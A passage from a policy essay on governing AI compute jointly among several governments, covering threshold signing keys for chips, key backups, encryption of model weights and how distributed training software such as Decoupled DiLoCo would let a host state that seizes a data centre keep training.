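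Under a nine-of-nine rule, permanently losing any one key would stop the chips for good. If each key had a 1% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing at least one of the nine would be almost 9%. Under a six-of-nine rule, the chips would keep working until the custodians had lost four keys.

Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the signing keys in different places, because an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. But each backup is another way to obtain a signature, and the rules for using it may be weaker than the rules for the original.

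If the nine governments put copies of all their keys in a shared vault that any five of them could open, five governments could produce all nine signatures the chips require. The host would then need four allies, as under the symmetric rule, and the treaty's unanimity requirement would add no protection. If one company ran the vault from an office in the host country, the host might need no allies.

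Wu and colleagues analyse a company that requires two of three managers to approve a payment. If one identity service can recover all three managers' credentials, whoever controls that service can supply both approvals. A payment then needs the cooperation of only one independent party, although the threshold is still two.

Their most detailed example is Havenlon, their own company's system for producing digital signatures. Normally, five independently controlled parts must cooperate. Replacing the certificates that determine whose approval the device accepts reduces the number to three, removing the user and the online service, whose approval the device was supposed to require. The analysis covers one version of the design under stated assumptions, and does not show that anyone could do this to a device in use.

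For AI chips, the power to change the list of custodians is as important as the power to sign. The public keys in Petrie's chips are fixed, which is a drawback when a new government wants to join but an advantage during a seizure, because nobody can replace the list with one that names only the host's friends.

Each custodian could keep backups under its own control and outside the territory of any likely host. Recovering a key would then still require the government that owned it. A small country might have nowhere safe to keep a distant backup except in an ally's territory, and if that ally became the host, it could capture the key. A six-of-nine rule reduces the need for backups because it tolerates three lost keys.

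Petrie also suggests different signing keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not unlock every chip. If each site had its own batch, keys stolen for one site would not work at another. However, the governments would have more keys and backups to protect.

### Weights in storage and weights in use

Splitting the key to the weights among the custodians protects a stored copy about as well as a licence protects the chips. Under MacAskill's rule, a host that holds one key share would need five more to decrypt the model.

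Unlike the stored copies, a running copy must keep its weights in a form the chips can use, because training changes them at every step. By the time the run is under way, the custodians have combined their key shares, or the run began from new weights that nobody had encrypted. A host that seizes the site during the run has a usable model in its machines and doesn't need the stored copies.

The sealed devices that Petrie and colleagues propose would narrow this gap. They would encrypt weights before releasing them, possibly so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. The host could then continue training until its licence expired but could not move the model to ordinary chips. If sensors in the enclosure detected tampering, the device would erase its secrets, including its own key.

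The other eight custodian governments could not order the machines to erase the model, even if they saw the seizure happening. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate so that nobody can set it off remotely, which protects owners from sabotage.

Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking the rules on AI development would require many compromised chips, whereas extracting a powerful model might require only one. Once the host had a readable copy of the weights, licences would matter only if it had no other chips to use.

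Some hosts have many other machines. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for RAND (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), estimates that at the beginning of 2026 the United States had computing capacity equal to about 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 123,000 in Europe. An American host with a readable copy could abandon the licensed machines and continue training elsewhere, while a European host would have far less other capacity to use.

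Another defence is to split the model between countries so that no site ever holds all of it. A host that seized its site would capture only some of the weights and would need the other custodians to get the rest from the stored copies. This requires constant heavy traffic between sites, and losing any one site stops the run. Engineers usually try to avoid that, but here it would give every host country a veto over training.

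### Software that treats a seizure as a hardware fault

Recent methods for training across several sites are designed to keep a run going if a building is lost.

Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe a system from Google that divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner has a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. A central program, the syncer, collects parts of these copies, combines them and sends back an updated version. It works as follows:

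1. Each learner trains continuously and reports its progress, without waiting for the others.
2. The syncer waits until at least K of the M learners have reported.
3. It combines their work, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data. A missing learner gets a weight of zero.
4. It sends the result to the learners that are still active.
5. A learner that returns after a long failure copies the current state from another learner.

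The team calls K the minimum quorum. Most of the experiments used eight learners and set K to one, so training could continue with a single learner. The governments might require six of nine signatures while their own training software required only one of eight groups of machines.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the design by simulating failures. With 1.2 million simulated chips, each failing about once a year, the system spent 88% of its capacity on useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop failed machines. With eight learners, at least one was always working. A model with five billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, scored about the same on standard tests whichever system trained it.

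Another of their experiments is closer to a seizure. They trained a smaller model on four learners and repeatedly added up to twelve more when spare chips were available, as they might be at night. Each time the spare chips went away, the run shrank from sixteen learners to four. Repeatedly losing three quarters of the machines did no visible harm, as the finished model scored 60.7 on the language tests, compared with 60.6 for a run that had four learners throughout.

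A host with half of the learners might therefore be able to keep training without doing anything. When the other countries disconnected, the software would treat their absence as a fault and continue at about half speed. On a much smaller scale, Snellius kept training when the other two supercomputers left. If the syncer had been running abroad, the host might have to replace it, but the syncer needs only ordinary processors, and every learner has a complete copy of the model.

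Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models. The paper's experiments went up to nine billion parameters. The largest model in the company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), has 12 billion and was trained across four regions of the United States. The failures were also temporary, so they don't show what happens if half of the learners never return. The host would lose those learners' share of the data as well as their chips, and might have to adjust the training method.

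With the same software, the custodians could make a seizure harder by setting K to eight, so that no update goes through until all eight learners have reported. In a test with two types of chip running at different speeds, this requirement reduced useful training time from 100% to 84% because the faster machines had to wait. The custodians could accept a similar loss to make the run depend on every country's machines.

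But K is a setting in a program, and the host could change it because it controls the computers that run the program. To bind the host, the chips would have to enforce the requirement. The sealed devices of Petrie and colleagues could authenticate messages from one another, so in principle they could refuse to train without recent updates from machines in several countries. The host would then need cooperation from foreign data centres as well as foreign signatures. A broken cable could also stop the run, the problem Decoupled DiLoCo was meant to solve.

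### How many sites, and in whose territory

Spreading a training run over more buildings protects it from seizure by a single host only if the buildings are in different countries. One host could have seized the machines in all four regions of Google's test. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how companies could build smaller data centres in different grid regions and coordinate them as one cluster. Each site would then be a small part of the whole, but if they were all in one country, its government could still seize them all.

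If a joint project used all the American and European capacity that RAND counted at the beginning of 2026, the United States would hold about 92% of it. The United States could then seize the machines on its territory and continue the run at almost full speed, and a thirty-day licence would give it more than 27 full-cluster days instead of 15. Planned construction would only reduce the American share to about 86% by 2030. MacAskill's requirement to put half of the machines abroad would make a large difference, if the members could build them.

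If a training run were spread across many small sites, each host would have much less computing power to seize. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele describe Europe's separate clusters as individually too small for frontier work, and see distributed training as a way to combine them. They also expect it to make political agreement easier, because more countries would host part of the system. Their report is about building capacity, but the same arrangement would limit what any one government could do with a seized site. That government could continue the run, but perhaps too slowly to finish a leading model before its licence expired or its competitors caught up.

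*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, across more than one data centre. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that such methods have few policy implications for now, because each site is still too large to hide. This is reassuring about secret training, but a host that seizes a data centre doesn't need to hide it.

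### Whether the locks would hold

Any signature threshold works only if the chips keep checking signatures. A host that seizes the machines is the hardest adversary to stop from bypassing that check, because it has the chips, plenty of engineers and no need for secrecy. Petrie designed his off-switch mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars. He treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds as a more ambitious case, and does not promise that the design would stop it.

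Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because making tampering impossible is unrealistic. That standard makes sense for a treaty whose members still care about being caught, but it is much less useful after a host openly seizes the machines, because everyone already knows about the breach. In that case, the lock has to delay unauthorised training long enough for the other governments to respond.

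Who makes the lock therefore matters. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could build the protective enclosures for each other's chips, which would give each bloc a reason to make them as strong as possible. They would not let a rival make the processor that checks licences, because the rival might hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to shut down the other side's chips. They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices. If a future host had secretly weakened 1,000 devices, testing one in every thousand devices would give inspectors a 63% chance of finding at least one of the weakened ones.

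The supply of new chips also limits the host. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that governments could deliberately keep it that way. A host that broke with its partners might keep the machines it had seized but struggle to replace them as they failed. This limit would take effect over years, too slowly to stop a run that is weeks from completion.

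The other governments would also need to know whether the training had stopped, and the host would control most of the evidence. It could say it had shut the machines down and refuse to admit inspectors. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal a data centre by its heat, so outsiders could probably see whether a large site was still running. But they couldn't tell from heat and power use alone whether the chips were training a model or simulating the climate.
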